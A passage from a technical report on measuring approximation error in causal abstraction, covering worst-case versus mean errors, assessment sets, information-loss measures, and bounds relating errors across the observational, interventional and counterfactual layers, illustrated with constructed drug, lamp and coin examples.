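The worst-case L2 error based on Jensen-Shannon distance goes back to Eigil Rischel's 2020 work. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, state it for pairs of disjoint sets of high-level variables, **X**′ to intervene on and **Y**′ to look at. The error for one pair is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the distributions of **Y**′ produced by the two routes from an intervention on **X**′. The overall error is the supremum over all pairs, which is the largest value when there are finitely many.

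Beckers and colleagues give four versions of the maximum, which differ in what it is taken over. They allow any distance between two states of the high-level model, and they match the noise of the two models as favourably as possible. In the table, the distance is 0 if the models agree about the lamp and 1 if they disagree, and the noise is matched so that N′ is on only when N is on.

| What the error is | Value for the lamp |
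|---|---|
| Largest distance over all interventions and all values of the noise | 1 |
| Mean distance over the noise, for the worst intervention | 0.05 |
| Probability that the distance is at least β, for the worst intervention | 0.05 |
| Mean distance over the noise and over realisations, for the worst high-level intervention | 0.05 |

The first version is very strict. With X2 alone, the low-level lamp never lights but the high-level lamp lights whenever N′ is on, so the error is 1 no matter how rarely N′ is on.

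The second and third versions give the same figure only because two lamps either agree or don't. With a graded distance, the two versions can differ. A thermostat model that is always wrong by 0.1 degrees has the same mean error as one that is wrong in only one case out of a hundred, by 10 degrees. With β set to 1 degree, the third version gives 0 for the first model and 0.01 for the second.

In the fourth version, an intervention distribution specifies how likely each realisation of a high-level intervention is. Beckers and colleagues defend this with the example of heating a room to an average of 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce that average, but no real heater does this, especially if it has a fan. They think excluding such cases is often the whole point of an abstraction.

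A lottery over realisations gave the lamp an L2 error of 0 earlier but gives 0.05 here, because the steps are in a different order. Xia and Bareinboim's lottery averages the low-level answers before comparing them with the high-level one. Beckers and colleagues measure the distance for each realisation and then average the distances, so a prediction that is too low for one realisation cannot cancel one that is too high for another. Averaging the answers first suits someone who needs only the overall rate, while averaging the distances suits someone who will act on the prediction in each case.

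### What a mean leaves out

All four versions still use the error of the worst high-level intervention. An average error instead weights each intervention's error by its probability under some intervention distribution. If 1,000 interventions are equally likely, a mean error of 0.01 could mean that every intervention has an error of 0.01, or that 990 have no error and the other ten have the maximum error of 1.

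By Markov's inequality, if the mean error is m, the share of interventions with an error of at least t is at most m/t. With m = 0.01, at most 1% of interventions can have an error of 1 (a complete failure), at most 2% an error of 0.5 or more, and at most 10% an error of 0.1 or more. The bound therefore allows ten complete failures among 1,000 equally likely interventions. Ruling out even one would require a mean below 0.001, or below one in a million if there were a million interventions.

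The bound from Markov's inequality also holds only for the distribution used in the test. If half of the interventions people later carry out are among the ten bad ones, the mean error rises from 0.01 to 0.5. But if no intervention becomes more than k times as likely as it was in the test, the new mean is at most k times the old one.

The choice of distribution over interventions is particularly important for neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a framework for approximate transformations between deterministic causal models, since a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. Choosing an input to such a model is itself an intervention, and the result is a single output rather than a distribution. The total variation distance for any one intervention is therefore either 0 or 1. A value in between, such as the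 interchange intervention accuracy that the paper uses to quantify approximate abstraction, has to come from averaging over interventions.

Both ways of combining errors are open to abuse. One absurd intervention, like the superheated corner, can determine the maximum, and the average can be manipulated by choosing a convenient weighting. In the lamp example, the four settings of the switches have errors of 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, so their mean is 0.025. Two more interventions set only the lamp, and eight set the lamp and both switches. The models agree about all ten, so including them lowers the mean to 0.1/14, or about 0.007, and leaves the maximum at 0.05, though neither model has changed.

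Only the maximum error can support a claim that an explanation holds under every edit of a certain kind, because a single edit that breaks the explanation makes the claim false. The mean error is the right quantity for predicting how often an explanation will fail in use, provided the weights reflect the expected use rather than which edits were easy to test.

### Which interventions to include

Taking the maximum error over interventions requires a list of interventions but no weights. Zennaro and colleagues call the list of pairs (**X**′, **Y**′) an assessment set and describe four kinds. The complete set contains every pair. The causal set contains the pairs in which the intervention affects every variable in **Y**′. The parental set contains only interventions on the direct causes of **Y**′. A custom set contains the pairs the user cares about. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions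 Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) also allows the list to be limited to meaningful or relevant interventions.

The complete set can bring observational mismatches into an interventional error. In a model where smoking affects health, intervening on health doesn't change smoking, so the smoking rate stays at its observational value. In an example in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss*, that rate is 20% in the low-level model and 50% in the high-level one. The complete set would count this as an L2 error of 0.3 in total variation distance, even if both models gave the effects of smoking correctly. The causal set removes this pair of intervention and outcome. The parental set tests only the mechanisms, so its error also doesn't depend on how common the root causes are.

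A simulation by Zennaro and colleagues shows how a long list of interventions can lead to a less useful abstraction. A fictional laboratory wants to predict lung cancer after interventions on the environment, and it searches for the abstraction map with the smallest worst-case error. When the search used the causal set, the low-level cancer rates, translated through the chosen map, differed from the high-level rates by 22 to 28 percentage points. With the parental set, which was closer to what the laboratory wanted to know, the differences were 12 to 18 points. The causal set was longer, so the chosen map was a compromise between many interventions, most of them irrelevant to the laboratory. This is one simulated case, but the mechanism is general, because minimising the worst-case error means reducing the error for whichever intervention is currently worst, even if that intervention is irrelevant.

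Long lists also take a lot of computation. Ten high-level variables give 57,002 pairs of non-overlapping sets. If the distance cannot grow when variables are dropped, the largest distance for each **X**′ occurs when **Y**′ contains all the remaining variables, so 1,022 pairs are enough to find the maximum over the complete set. The parental set has only about one pair for each variable.

Testing only single-variable interventions would take even less computation, but it can miss errors. Suppose W1 and W2 are fair coins and the output Y is 1 exactly when they differ. If only one coin is set, Y is still 1 half the time, so a high-level model in which Y is a separate fair coin has no error on the output. When both coins are set, the low-level Y is fixed but the high-level Y is still random, so the distance is 0.5. Zennaro and colleagues prove that zero error for two interventions separately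 does not imply zero error for both together. Beckers and colleagues insist on arbitrary interventions for this reason. They criticise an older measure that counts the pairs of variables for which two models disagree about the effect of one on the other, because it tests one variable at a time and does not account for the size of each disagreement.

### Errors in a changed environment

An error can also depend on the noise distribution, sometimes called the environment. The lamp's L1 error was 0 because each switch was on half the time. If X1 is on 90% of the time and X2 only 10%, then when exactly one switch is on, it is X1 almost 99% of the time. The low-level lamp lights in about 9.9% of those cases, while the high-level model still gives 5%. The L2 error also depends on how often N is on. If N is on 30% of the time instead of 10%, the error with X1 alone rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

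*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) combines errors in two steps, first over interventions and then over environments. Each step can use a mean or a maximum. According to the paper's survey, most earlier methods for learning abstractions fixed the environment and took either a mean or a supremum over interventions. The paper's method takes the mean error over interventions, then the largest value of that mean over all environments within a given Wasserstein radius of the one estimated from data. A radius of zero gives the usual approach with one fixed environment, while a very large radius comes close to requiring the abstraction to hold in all environments.

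The order of averaging over interventions and taking the worst environment matters. Suppose one intervention has an error of 0.2 in the first environment and none in the second, while another has the reverse. Averaging first gives 0.1 in both environments, so the worst environment also gives 0.1. Taking each intervention's worst environment first gives 0.2. An intervention's error can therefore exceed the mean error in the worst environment. Felekis and colleagues note that even zero error guarantees a match only for interventions that have positive probability under the chosen distribution.

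If the abstraction map multiplies the low-level values by a matrix T, the mean squared mismatch in the worst environment is provably at most the mean over interventions of (r_h + z + r_l · ‖T‖)². Here z is the size of the mismatch for an intervention in the original environment, r_h and r_l are the largest shifts allowed in the noise of the high-level and low-level models, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which the map can stretch a shift. A map with a small mismatch in the original environment may therefore be a poor choice if it greatly amplifies changes in the low-level noise.

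In their experiments with simple linear simulations, the method was marginally more accurate without protection against shifts when the test data were clean, but it became less accurate than the protected version as the share of corrupted data grew. On images of coloured digits with fully corrupted test data, the protected method had a mean error of 215, compared with 22,201 without protection and 471 for the best competing method. On real data from battery manufacturing, the errors were 297 and 320, with standard deviations of about 168 and 148, so that result is much weaker evidence. All these errors are means over interventions and test data. They indicate that training against a worst case can improve average performance after a shift, but they do not measure worst-case performance.

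### Zero error from an uninformative model

A model can have a small error because it contains little information, whichever distance and way of combining errors are used. Zennaro and colleagues illustrate this with a low-level model in which smoking causes tar deposits, which cause lung cancer. A second laboratory's high-level model has only smoking and a health variable that stands for lung cancer. If nobody smokes, the cancer rate is 10% in the low-level model and 60% in the high-level model. If everybody smokes, the rates are 34% and 80%. The interventional error is about 0.385 with natural logarithms, or about 0.463 with base-2 logarithms.

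They then consider a high-level model with one variable that has one possible value. Under every low-level intervention, both routes lead to that value with certainty, so the error is 0. Judged by this number alone, a model that cannot represent the difference between smoking and not smoking is the better abstraction. The lamp's error also becomes 0 at all three causal layers if the abstraction map merges "lit" and "dark" into a single value.

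To detect this, Zennaro and colleagues add measures that also translate high-level values back to low-level ones. Since a high-level value may correspond to several low-level ones, they split its probability evenly among them, though they concede that an even split may be physically meaningless. In the insurance example, each of the two cheap plans would get a weight of 50%, whatever share of customers has it. Their four measures differ in where the two routes start and end.

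| Measure | Intervention starts in | Answers compared in |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | low-level model | high-level terms |
| Interventional information loss | low-level model | low-level terms |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | high-level model | high-level terms |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | high-level model | low-level terms |

Interventional information loss is always the largest of these measures and superresolution information loss the smallest, though they can be equal. In the lamp example, the lamp has the same two values in both models, so the measures differ only in their starting point. Starting from a particular low-level setting, such as X1 alone, gives a total variation distance of 0.05, while starting from X′ = 1 and spreading it evenly over the two realisations gives 0.

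If the map merges "lit" and "dark" into one value, the consistency error is still zero, but the information loss is not. With both switches on, the low-level lamp is certainly lit. The high-level model gives only "lit or dark", and translating that back to the low level gives a 50% chance of each. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.5.

In another simulation, Zennaro and colleagues show that the choice of measure can change the abstraction map. The low-level model includes smoking, coughing and fatigue, and the task is to merge coughing and fatigue into one health variable with two values. Minimising the consistency error produced a map with an error of only 0.029, but it groups patients who have neither symptom with those who have both, and puts patients with exactly one symptom in the other group. Minimising information loss produced a map that separates patients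 with both symptoms from everyone else, with a loss of 0.160.

Each map did better at the job its measure was designed for. With the first map, the share of patients selected for further tests was almost the same in the two models, at 60.7% and 60.0% when nobody smoked. With the second, the shares were 41.3% and 49.8%. But the first map was much worse for predicting car accidents from the high-level result, which requires going back to the original symptoms. The full low-level model gave an accident rate of 76.6% if everybody smoked, while the prediction was 68.0% with the second map and 34.1% with the first.

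However, information loss can be smaller for the less detailed model. In the example with tar deposits, translating the one-value model back gives every patient a 50% chance of lung cancer. If nobody smokes, the correct rate is 10%, so the total variation distance is 0.4. The two-variable model gives 60%, a distance of 0.5. If everybody smokes, the distances are 0.16 for the one-value model and 0.46 for the two-variable model. The one-value model therefore has the smaller information loss on lung cancer, even though it doesn't distinguish smokers from non-smokers, because the two-variable model's rates are so far off. The two-variable model does at least get the direction of the effect right. Smoking raises the cancer rate by 24 percentage points in the low-level model and by 20 in the two-variable model, but none of the four measures includes a comparison of these increases.

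## When a small error at a higher layer limits a lower one

Schooltink and Zennaro proved that exact consistency at the interventional layer (L2) implies exact consistency at the observational layer (L1), since observing a system amounts to intervening on none of its variables. Approximate consistency gives a much weaker guarantee. A high-level model with an L2 error of 0.01 can have an L1 error of 1.

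### The proof for exact agreement

Write P_low(**x**) for the total probability of all the realisations of a high-level value **x**. The proof then has three steps:

1. Apply the null intervention, do(∅), which sets no variables. Consistency at L2 covers every set of variables to intervene on, including the empty set. The two models therefore give the same probability to **x**, and the same probability to **x** and **y** together.
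2. Drop the do(∅). The null intervention changes nothing, so these are also the observational probabilities.
3. Divide the joint probability by the probability of **x**:

P_low(**y** | **x**) = P_low(**x**, **y**) / P_low(**x**) = P_high(**x**, **y**) / P_high(**x**) = P_high(**y** | **x**).

Schooltink and Zennaro require every high-level value to have at least one realisation, since otherwise the low-level side of the equation would be empty. The division also requires **x** to have positive probability.

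The proof uses only one intervention, so a high-level model can be wrong about all the others and still be consistent at L1, as the two-dose drug model was.

### Dividing a small error by a small probability

If the L2 error is small but not zero, the two joint distributions are nearly equal after the first two steps. The third step can then enlarge the difference, up to the limit already used for the lamp's L3 error.

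Let P be the low-level joint distribution of **X** and **Y** after translation into high-level terms, let Q be the high-level one, and let d be the total variation distance between them. Suppose that P(**x**) is at least as large as Q(**x**). Then for any event A about **Y**,

P(A | **x**) − Q(A | **x**) = P(A, **x**)/P(**x**) − Q(A, **x**)/Q(**x**) ≤ [P(A, **x**) − Q(A, **x**)]/P(**x**) ≤ d/P(**x**).

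The first inequality holds because dividing Q(A, **x**) by the larger number makes the subtracted term smaller. The second holds because P and Q differ by at most d on any event. The largest value of the left-hand side over all events A is the total variation distance between the two conditional distributions, so that distance is at most d/P(**x**). If Q(**x**) is larger, the same argument gives d/Q(**x**), which is smaller than d/P(**x**). The bound therefore holds with the probability of **x** from either model, and the high-level one is usually easier to compute.

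This derivation was made for this report, but probability theorists have long used similar bounds. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025), a paper about learning logical formulas, has a lemma with the bound 2d/P(**x**). The extra factor of 2 comes from allowing for a mismatch of d in the probability of **x** and a separate mismatch of d in the joint probability of A and **x**. *Locality Bounds for Sampling Hamming Slices* (2024) describes as standard the fact that close distributions remain close after conditioning. How close they remain depends on the event being conditioned on, and *Independent Process Approximations for Random Combinatorial Structures* (2013) gives the practical rule that the event's probability must be large relative to the original approximation error. None of these works is about causal models.

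Conditioning on an event that nearly always happens changes the distance between two distributions only slightly. A lemma in *Off-policy estimation of linear functionals* (2022) covers events with probability at least 1 − ε under both distributions, where ε is at most 1/4. If the distance is d before conditioning, it is between d − 4ε and d/(1 − ε) + 2ε afterwards.

### A drug that 1% of patients take

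Another constructed example reaches the bound. Let X record whether a patient takes a drug and Y whether the patient has a stroke. In both models, 1% of patients take the drug. In the low-level model, nobody has a stroke. In the high-level model, 1% of patients have a hidden illness that makes them take the drug and gives them a stroke. The drug has no effect in either model.

| Question | Low-level model | High-level model | Distance |
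|---|---|---|---|
| L2: no intervention | 1% take the drug, no strokes | 1% take the drug and have a stroke | 0.01 |
| L2: everybody takes the drug | no strokes | 1% have a stroke | 0.01 |
| L2: nobody takes the drug | no strokes | 1% have a stroke | 0.01 |
| L2: stroke set to yes or to no | 1% take the drug | 1% take the drug | 0 |
| L1: patients who take the drug | no strokes | all have a stroke | 1 |

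The models agree when both variables are set, so the worst-case L2 error is 0.01. The L1 error among patients who take the drug is 1, which equals the bound of 0.01/0.01. The bound is also attained for smaller conditional errors. If the illness causes a stroke in only a fifth of those who have it, the L2 error falls to 0.002 and the L1 error to 0.2.

Under Schooltink and Zennaro's definition, which uses conditional distributions at L1, an L2 error of exactly 0 forces the L1 error to be 0, but a nonzero L2 error can come with an L1 error a hundred times as large. No fixed multiple of the L2 error bounds the L1 error, because the drug can be arbitrarily rare.

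The mean conditional error stays much closer to the joint distance d. In the example, the models disagree completely about a group containing 1% of the patients and agree about the group containing the other 99%, so the mean is 0.01, the same as d. *A note on Sarnak processes* (2024) proves an equality of this kind when X and Y are independent in one of the two distributions. The same calculation works whenever X has the same distribution in both models. If it doesn't, the mean conditional error can be larger than d, but never more than 2d, because the mismatch in the distribution of X adds at most another d.

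An analyst can therefore rely on a small joint error when making predictions for all incoming patients, but not when making them only for patients on this drug.

### What joint distributions guarantee

Rischel and Weichwald avoid the division. For each set of high-level variables to intervene on, they compare the two models' joint distributions over all the high-level variables, and they take the largest distance as the error. These sets include the empty set, so one of the distances is between the joint observational distributions. If the L1 error is defined as this distance, it cannot exceed the L2 error. In the drug example, both are 0.01 in total variation distance.

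The null intervention also needs no choice of realisation, because it sets no variables. The inequality therefore holds whether one draws the realisations of a high-level intervention at random or runs them one at a time.

Rischel and Weichwald themselves use Jensen-Shannon distance, whose square is the average information, in bits, that an outcome gives about which model produced it. Without any intervention, the outcome for 99% of patients in the drug example is "no drug, no stroke", which is equally likely under both models and so gives no information. The outcomes for the other 1% identify the model with certainty. The average is therefore 0.01 bits, and the distance is 0.1. But among patients who take the drug, every outcome identifies the model, so the distance is 1.

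This also gives the bound for Jensen-Shannon distance. When **X** has the same distribution in both models, the information an outcome gives is the average of the information at each value of **X**. If the joint distance is s, the conditional distance at **x** is therefore at most s/√P(**x**), which here is 0.1/√0.01 = 1.

### Tests that leave out the null intervention

All of this depends on testing the null intervention, which an L2 test can easily omit. Suppose a hidden fair coin sets both X and Y in the low-level model, while X′ and Y′ are two separate fair coins in the high-level model. If somebody sets X, Y is still 1 half the time in both models, and the same is true of X if somebody sets Y. The two models therefore agree exactly under every intervention that sets at least one variable. But with no intervention, X and Y are always equal, while X′ and Y′ are equal only half the time,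 so the L1 error is 0.5. With a hundred-sided die in place of each coin, it would be 0.99.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, propose an error measure whose sampling scheme has this gap. They average the mismatch between two models over random interventions. To generate each intervention, they draw the number of high-level variables to set, then choose the variables and their values. The number is always at least one, so they never sample the null intervention. If the measure compares output distributions, it assigns an error of 0 to the pair of models with the hidden coin.

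Leaving out the null intervention was sensible for Méloux and colleagues, who wanted to detect wrong explanations that look right in observational data. In six controlled experiments, each wrong explanation either matched the correct one observationally or failed only under particular interventions, and their measure detected all six. A null intervention would have added little there. But a low score on a test that omits it places no limit on the L1 error. The causal and parental assessment sets of Zennaro and colleagues also omit the null intervention, since they contain only interventions that affect the outcome.

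Adding the null intervention back takes little compute, because it only requires running the low-level model without intervening. But if the L2 error is a mean, the null intervention also needs a reasonable weight. If the mean mismatch is m and the null intervention has weight w, the mismatch under the null intervention can be as large as m/w. With a mean of 0.001 and a weight of 1%, it can reach 0.1, and the conditional error could then be as high as 1 for evidence that occurs in 10% of cases.

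### From counterfactuals to interventions

The step from L3 to L2 works the same way. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) describes the layers in terms of potential outcomes, the outcomes a person would have under each treatment. L3 questions generally depend on the joint distribution of several potential outcomes, and L2 questions only on the distribution of each one separately.

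For approximate models, a joint L3 mismatch of d therefore means that each L2 mismatch is at most d, as it did for the lamp. Dropping outcomes cannot increase total variation distance, and *A numbers-on-foreheads game* (2015) proves the same for any function applied to both random variables, even a randomized one. If one of the interventions is the null intervention, the limit also applies to the joint observational distribution.

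Conditioning on rare evidence again removes the limit on the error. Suppose a hospital gives a drug to all its patients and 1% of them die. In the low-level model, all the patients who died would also have died without the drug. In the high-level model, the drug killed them, and nobody would have died without it. The models agree about everything that happens in the hospital. If the hospital stopped using the drug, the death rate would be 1% in the low-level model and 0% in the high-level model, a distance of 0.01. The joint distribution over what happens to a patient with and without the drug also differs by only 0.01.

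The probability that a patient who died would have survived without the drug is 0 in the low-level model and 1 in the high-level model, so the error is 1. Wu and Wang call this the probability of necessary causation and connect it with the but-for test in law, under which a defendant is responsible only if the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct. A court applying this test would reach opposite verdicts with the two models, even though their predictions about drug policy differ by one percentage point.

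Some questions about interventions also condition on what people chose, such as what fraction of the patients who take the stroke drug would have a stroke if they stopped. The average treatment effect on the treated rests on questions like this. Wu and Wang count it as L2 because it needs only the separate distributions of the potential outcomes among people who took the treatment, though they note that Pearl's notation also allows it to count as L3. The bound is the same either way. Only 1% of patients take the drug, so a joint mismatch of 0.01 allows an error of 1. The error is 1 here because, if these patients stopped, none of them would have a stroke in the low-level model and all of them would in the high-level one.

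It is safer to include such questions in the higher-layer test. If the L2 error covers distributions conditional on what one observes after each intervention, then the L1 questions are those that follow the null intervention, so their error can't exceed the L2 maximum. Including them makes the L2 error larger, and in the stroke example it would be 1.

### Evidence about a single realisation

Even exact agreement at L2 may not help someone who can see more detail than the high-level model contains. Suppose a pharmacy sells the same pill under two brand names, and X is the brand a patient buys, 1 or 2. Each patient is wealthy with probability 1/2, and wealth is unobserved. Wealthy patients buy brand 1 and recover, and the others buy brand 2 and do not recover. The brand has no effect on recovery. The abstraction map sends both brands to a single value, "takes the pill", and in the high-level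 model half of those who take it recover.

Half the patients recover in both models whichever brand an intervention assigns, so the L2 error is 0. The L1 error is also 0 when we condition on the patient taking the pill. But a pharmacist who sees a patient buy brand 1 can infer that the patient will recover, while the high-level model gives a probability of one half, so the error for this realisation is 0.5.

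The bound d/P(**x**) doesn't apply here, although d is 0 and brand 1 is not rare. It compares distributions after translation, when buying brand 1 is no longer an event. A stronger condition on the higher layers wouldn't help either. The two brands have identical effects for every patient, so the map satisfies Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition, and the high-level model is consistent even at L3 if it uses a coin to decide who recovers. Only a comparison at L1, one realisation at a time, would reveal that the merged values are evidence of different things despite having the same effects.

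### When a bound may be quoted

The claim at the higher layer must also cover the lower layer's queries. Xia and Bareinboim point out that a model can be called an abstraction for all of L2 or just for a single causal effect, P(y | do(x)). A claim about a single effect leaves out the null intervention, so it has no consequences for L1.

A similar gap arises when several low-level models each describe part of a high-level one. Schooltink and Zennaro give the example of an ecosystem in which one research group models hunting, squirrels and deer, and another models predators, squirrels and deer. Their error for each low-level model is a maximum over only the high-level variables that the model covers. Both errors could be 0 without limiting the error in answering a question about predators in areas with a lot of hunting, because neither low-level model contains both predators and hunting. They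 also show that exact agreement with every low-level model does not always determine the high-level distribution.

The table states the bounds for total variation distance. Each row assumes that the comparison includes all the variables in the lower-layer question.

| Known about the higher layer | Limit at the lower layer |
|---|---|
| Largest joint L2 mismatch is d, null intervention included | Joint L1 mismatch is at most d |
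| The same, and **x** has probability P(**x**) | L1 error given **x** is at most d/P(**x**) |
| Mean joint L2 mismatch is m, null intervention has weight w | Joint L1 mismatch is at most m/w, and L1 error given **x** at most m/(w · P(**x**)) |
| L2 mismatch is known only for interventions that set something | None |
| Joint L3 mismatch is d | L2 mismatch is at most d for each intervention in the L3 question |
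| Any of the above, but the evidence is a single realisation | None |

Anyone quoting the second row has to give the probability of the evidence along with the error. Guaranteeing a conditional error of at most 0.05 requires a joint mismatch of no more than 0.005 for a group that makes up 10% of cases, and no more than 0.0005 for a group that makes up 1%.

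## When agreement at a lower layer leaves a higher one open

The first high-level model of the two-dose cancer drug matched every observation but had an L2 error of 0.353. Hierarchy theorems show that such gaps are normal, but not how large they are. The size of a gap depends on how often the value an intervention sets also occurs naturally, and on the assumptions made about the two models.

### The hierarchy theorems

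Bareinboim and colleagues define a collapse of the causal hierarchy for a single SCM. L2 collapses to L1 for a given SCM if every SCM with the same endogenous variables and the same L1 answers also has the same L2 answers. Observational data would then determine the effect of every intervention. Similarly, L3 collapses to L2 if experiments would determine the answer to every counterfactual question. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that the hierarchy almost never collapses.

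"Almost never" here means that an SCM drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse. Two SCMs count as the same if they agree on every L3 answer. With finitely many variables and values, K probabilities describe each SCM up to this equivalence, so each one is a point in a K-dimensional cube. The points at which any collapse occurs have a total volume of zero.

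L2 never collapses to L1. If the variables of an SCM depend on one another, one can build a second SCM with the same L1 distribution in which a single noise variable sets all of them and none affects any other. If the variables are all independent, one can add an effect that leaves the L1 distribution unchanged.

In some models, the L2 answers determine every L3 answer. For example, if X is a fair coin and Y copies X, then Y always takes whatever value an experimenter gives X. Only one function does this, so no counterfactual question remains open. To show that such cases are exceptional, Bareinboim and colleagues change what happens in rare settings of the noise, so that the changes cancel out at L2. In their drug example, where doctors prescribe mostly for hypertension, they move a probability of 0.005 to each of two new noise settings. All L1 and L2 answers stay the same, but the probability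 that a patient would survive both with and without hypertension rises by 0.005. The disagreement that the theorem guarantees at L3 can therefore be tiny.

Xia and Bareinboim proved that a high-level model that is consistent with the low-level model at one layer will almost never be consistent at a higher one. This applies, for example, to a model trained until it fits the translated observational data perfectly. The result doesn't conflict with their method for building a high-level model that is consistent at all three layers, because that method starts from the complete low-level model rather than from data.

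Ibeling and Icard asked whether an investigator could ever find out that L3 had collapsed to L2. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of statistical tests rarely accepts it when it is false and, when it is true, becomes certain to accept it as data accumulate. Verifiable hypotheses correspond to open sets of distributions. The L2 distributions that settle every L3 question form a meager set, which is a countable union of sets that each miss some smaller open region inside every open region. A meager set contains no nonempty open set, so no test can verify a collapse, even if the investigator can repeat every possible experiment without limit and knows the order in which the variables take their values. In the copied-coin example, we would also expect a million perfect copies if Y failed to copy X once in a trillion trials.

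Both theorems are about the space of all SCMs. Engineers deliberately choose deterministic functions, so a smooth distribution over SCMs is a poor guide to how often a collapse occurs in the systems they build. For a neural network, recording the input can close the gap between L2 and L3.

### Zero error at one layer and a large error at the next

Two constructed examples show how large the gaps can be. In the first, a hidden cause takes one of k values with equal probability and sets both X and Y to that value, so X has no effect on Y. In the high-level model, X′ takes the same k values with equal probability and Y′ copies X′. Without intervention, both models produce the same joint distribution, so the L1 error is 0. But when X and X′ are set to x, Y equals x with probability 1/k, while Y′ always equals x. The L2 error is therefore 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two values, 0.9 for ten and 0.99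 for a hundred. The L2 error can thus be arbitrarily close to 1 even when the L1 error is 0.

The second example has no error at L1 or L2. X and N are independent fair coins, and a separate variable S is 1 with probability g and otherwise 0. The low-level outcome is

Y = (S and X) xor N,

so Y is the opposite of N when S and X are both 1, and equals N otherwise. In the high-level model, Y′ is a fair coin that ignores X′. Since N is fair, its opposite is fair too, and Y is 1 half the time whatever X is and however X got its value. Observations and experiments therefore give the same results in both models.

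A counterfactual question compares what Y would be with X = 0 and with X = 1 for the same S and N.

| Y with X = 0 | Y with X = 1 | Low-level probability | High-level probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − g)/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | g/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | g/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (1 − g)/2 | 1/2 |

The total variation distance is ½ · 4 · g/2 = g. Conditioning on evidence gives the same value, because when X was 1 and Y was 0, the probability that Y would have been 1 if X had been 0 is g in the low-level model and 0 in the high-level one.

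When g = 1, this is, up to relabelling, the earlier example in which a second coin decides whether Y copies X or takes the opposite value. Ibeling and Icard give an example with the same structure for smaller values of g. Even unlimited experiments on X and Y could not distinguish g = 0 from g = 1.

### What observational agreement still rules out

Agreement at L1 does limit the L2 error in some cases. If a health official makes everybody take a drug, nothing changes for the people who would have taken it anyway. Let A be any event about the outcome. Dividing the population by the natural value of X gives

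P(A | do(x)) = P(A, x) + P(A would occur under do(x), and X is naturally not x).

The first term on the right is an L1 probability. The second is at least 0 and at most 1 − P(x). It follows that

P(A, x) ≤ P(A | do(x)) ≤ P(A, x) + 1 − P(x).

These are the natural bounds on a causal effect, which Ibeling and Icard also use for binary variables. If two models have the same L1 distribution, their probabilities of A under do(x) both lie in this interval, which has width 1 − P(x). Since this holds for every event A, the total variation distance between the two models under do(x) is at most 1 − P(x). The example with k values reaches this limit, which is 1 − 1/k because each value of X has probability 1/k.

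The two-dose drug does too. In the low-level model, 34% of patients take both doses, and 29% take both and recover. The natural bounds on the recovery rate if everybody had to take both are therefore 0.29 and 0.95. Xia and Bareinboim construct two high-level models that fit the observational data exactly. One gives a rate of 0.95, which would lead a scientist to call the treatment extremely effective, and the other gives 0.29, which would lead a scientist to call it harmful. The correct rate is 0.5. Someone with only the L1 data could choose the midpoint, 0.62, as an estimate and be wrong by at most 0.33. If they used the observed recovery rate of 0.853 instead, they could be wrong by as much as 0.563.

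When a high-level value has several realisations, P(x) must be the probability of the particular realisation being set. The upper bound equals 1 − P(not A, x). Replacing the realisation with the whole high-level value cannot lower P(A, x) or P(not A, x), so the interval for the high-level value lies inside the interval for each of its realisations. Both models' answers therefore lie in the realisation's wider interval. For the lamp, X1 alone is on a quarter of the time, so the limit is 0.75. Using the probability of X′ = 1, which is 1/2, would make the limit too small. The actual error was only 0.05, so the bound can be very loose.

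If the joint L1 error is d instead of 0, the limit rises to 1 − P(x) + d, because the probabilities of "not A, and x" can differ by at most d.

The natural bounds are most useful when an intervention sets a variable to the value it usually has. If 95% of patients already take a drug, two models with the same L1 distribution can differ by at most 0.05 in the probability they assign to any outcome if everybody took it. For interventions on many variables at once, the limit on this difference is usually close to 1. Any one setting of ten independent fair coins has a probability of 1/1,024, so the limit is 0.999. For the edited pictures of coloured digits, whose combinations never occurred in the original data, the limit was 1.

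*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) considers two outcomes that are equally probable whenever a certain cause is observed. Systems in which their probabilities would differ if somebody set that cause have measure zero, because hidden influences would have to cancel the difference exactly. Equal observational probabilities are therefore some evidence that two low-level outcomes can share a high-level value, although the result requires exact equality, which no finite sample can establish. This does not contradict the hierarchy theorems, because the result compares two outcomes within one system, where nobody arranged the equality. A high-level model trained on observational data matches those data by design, so its agreement at L1 is not a coincidence.

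### Bounds on counterfactuals

Observations and experiments together also limit the answers to counterfactual questions. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived bounds on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a drug, this is the share of patients who would survive with the drug and die without it. Write p₁ for the survival rate if everybody takes the drug and p₀ for the rate if nobody does. Experiments alone give

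max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

The upper bound holds because two events cannot occur together more often than either occurs alone. The lower bound holds because a drug that raises the survival rate by some amount must save at least that share of patients.

In the drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, p₁ is 0.25 and p₀ is 0.4, so the PNS is between 0 and 0.25. Observational data narrow the range. Let p be the natural survival rate and a the share of patients who either take the drug and survive or do without it and die. The full bounds are

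max(0, p₁ − p₀, p − p₀, p₁ − p) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀, a, p₁ − p₀ + 1 − a).

With p = 0.442 and a = 0.698, the PNS is between 0.042 and 0.152. The true value, computed from the complete SCM, is 0.075.

Looking separately at the patients who took the drug and those who did not gives the same numbers. The percentages below are shares of all patients.

1. 29% took the drug, and 21.5% took it and survived.
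2. 40% would survive without the drug. Of these, 22.7% did go without it, so the other 17.3% are among those who took it. The remaining 11.7% took the drug and would have died without it.
3. Among those who took the drug, the 21.5% who survived and the 11.7% who would have died without it add up to 33.2%. Since the group contains only 29%, at least 4.2% must be in both, and at most 11.7% can be.
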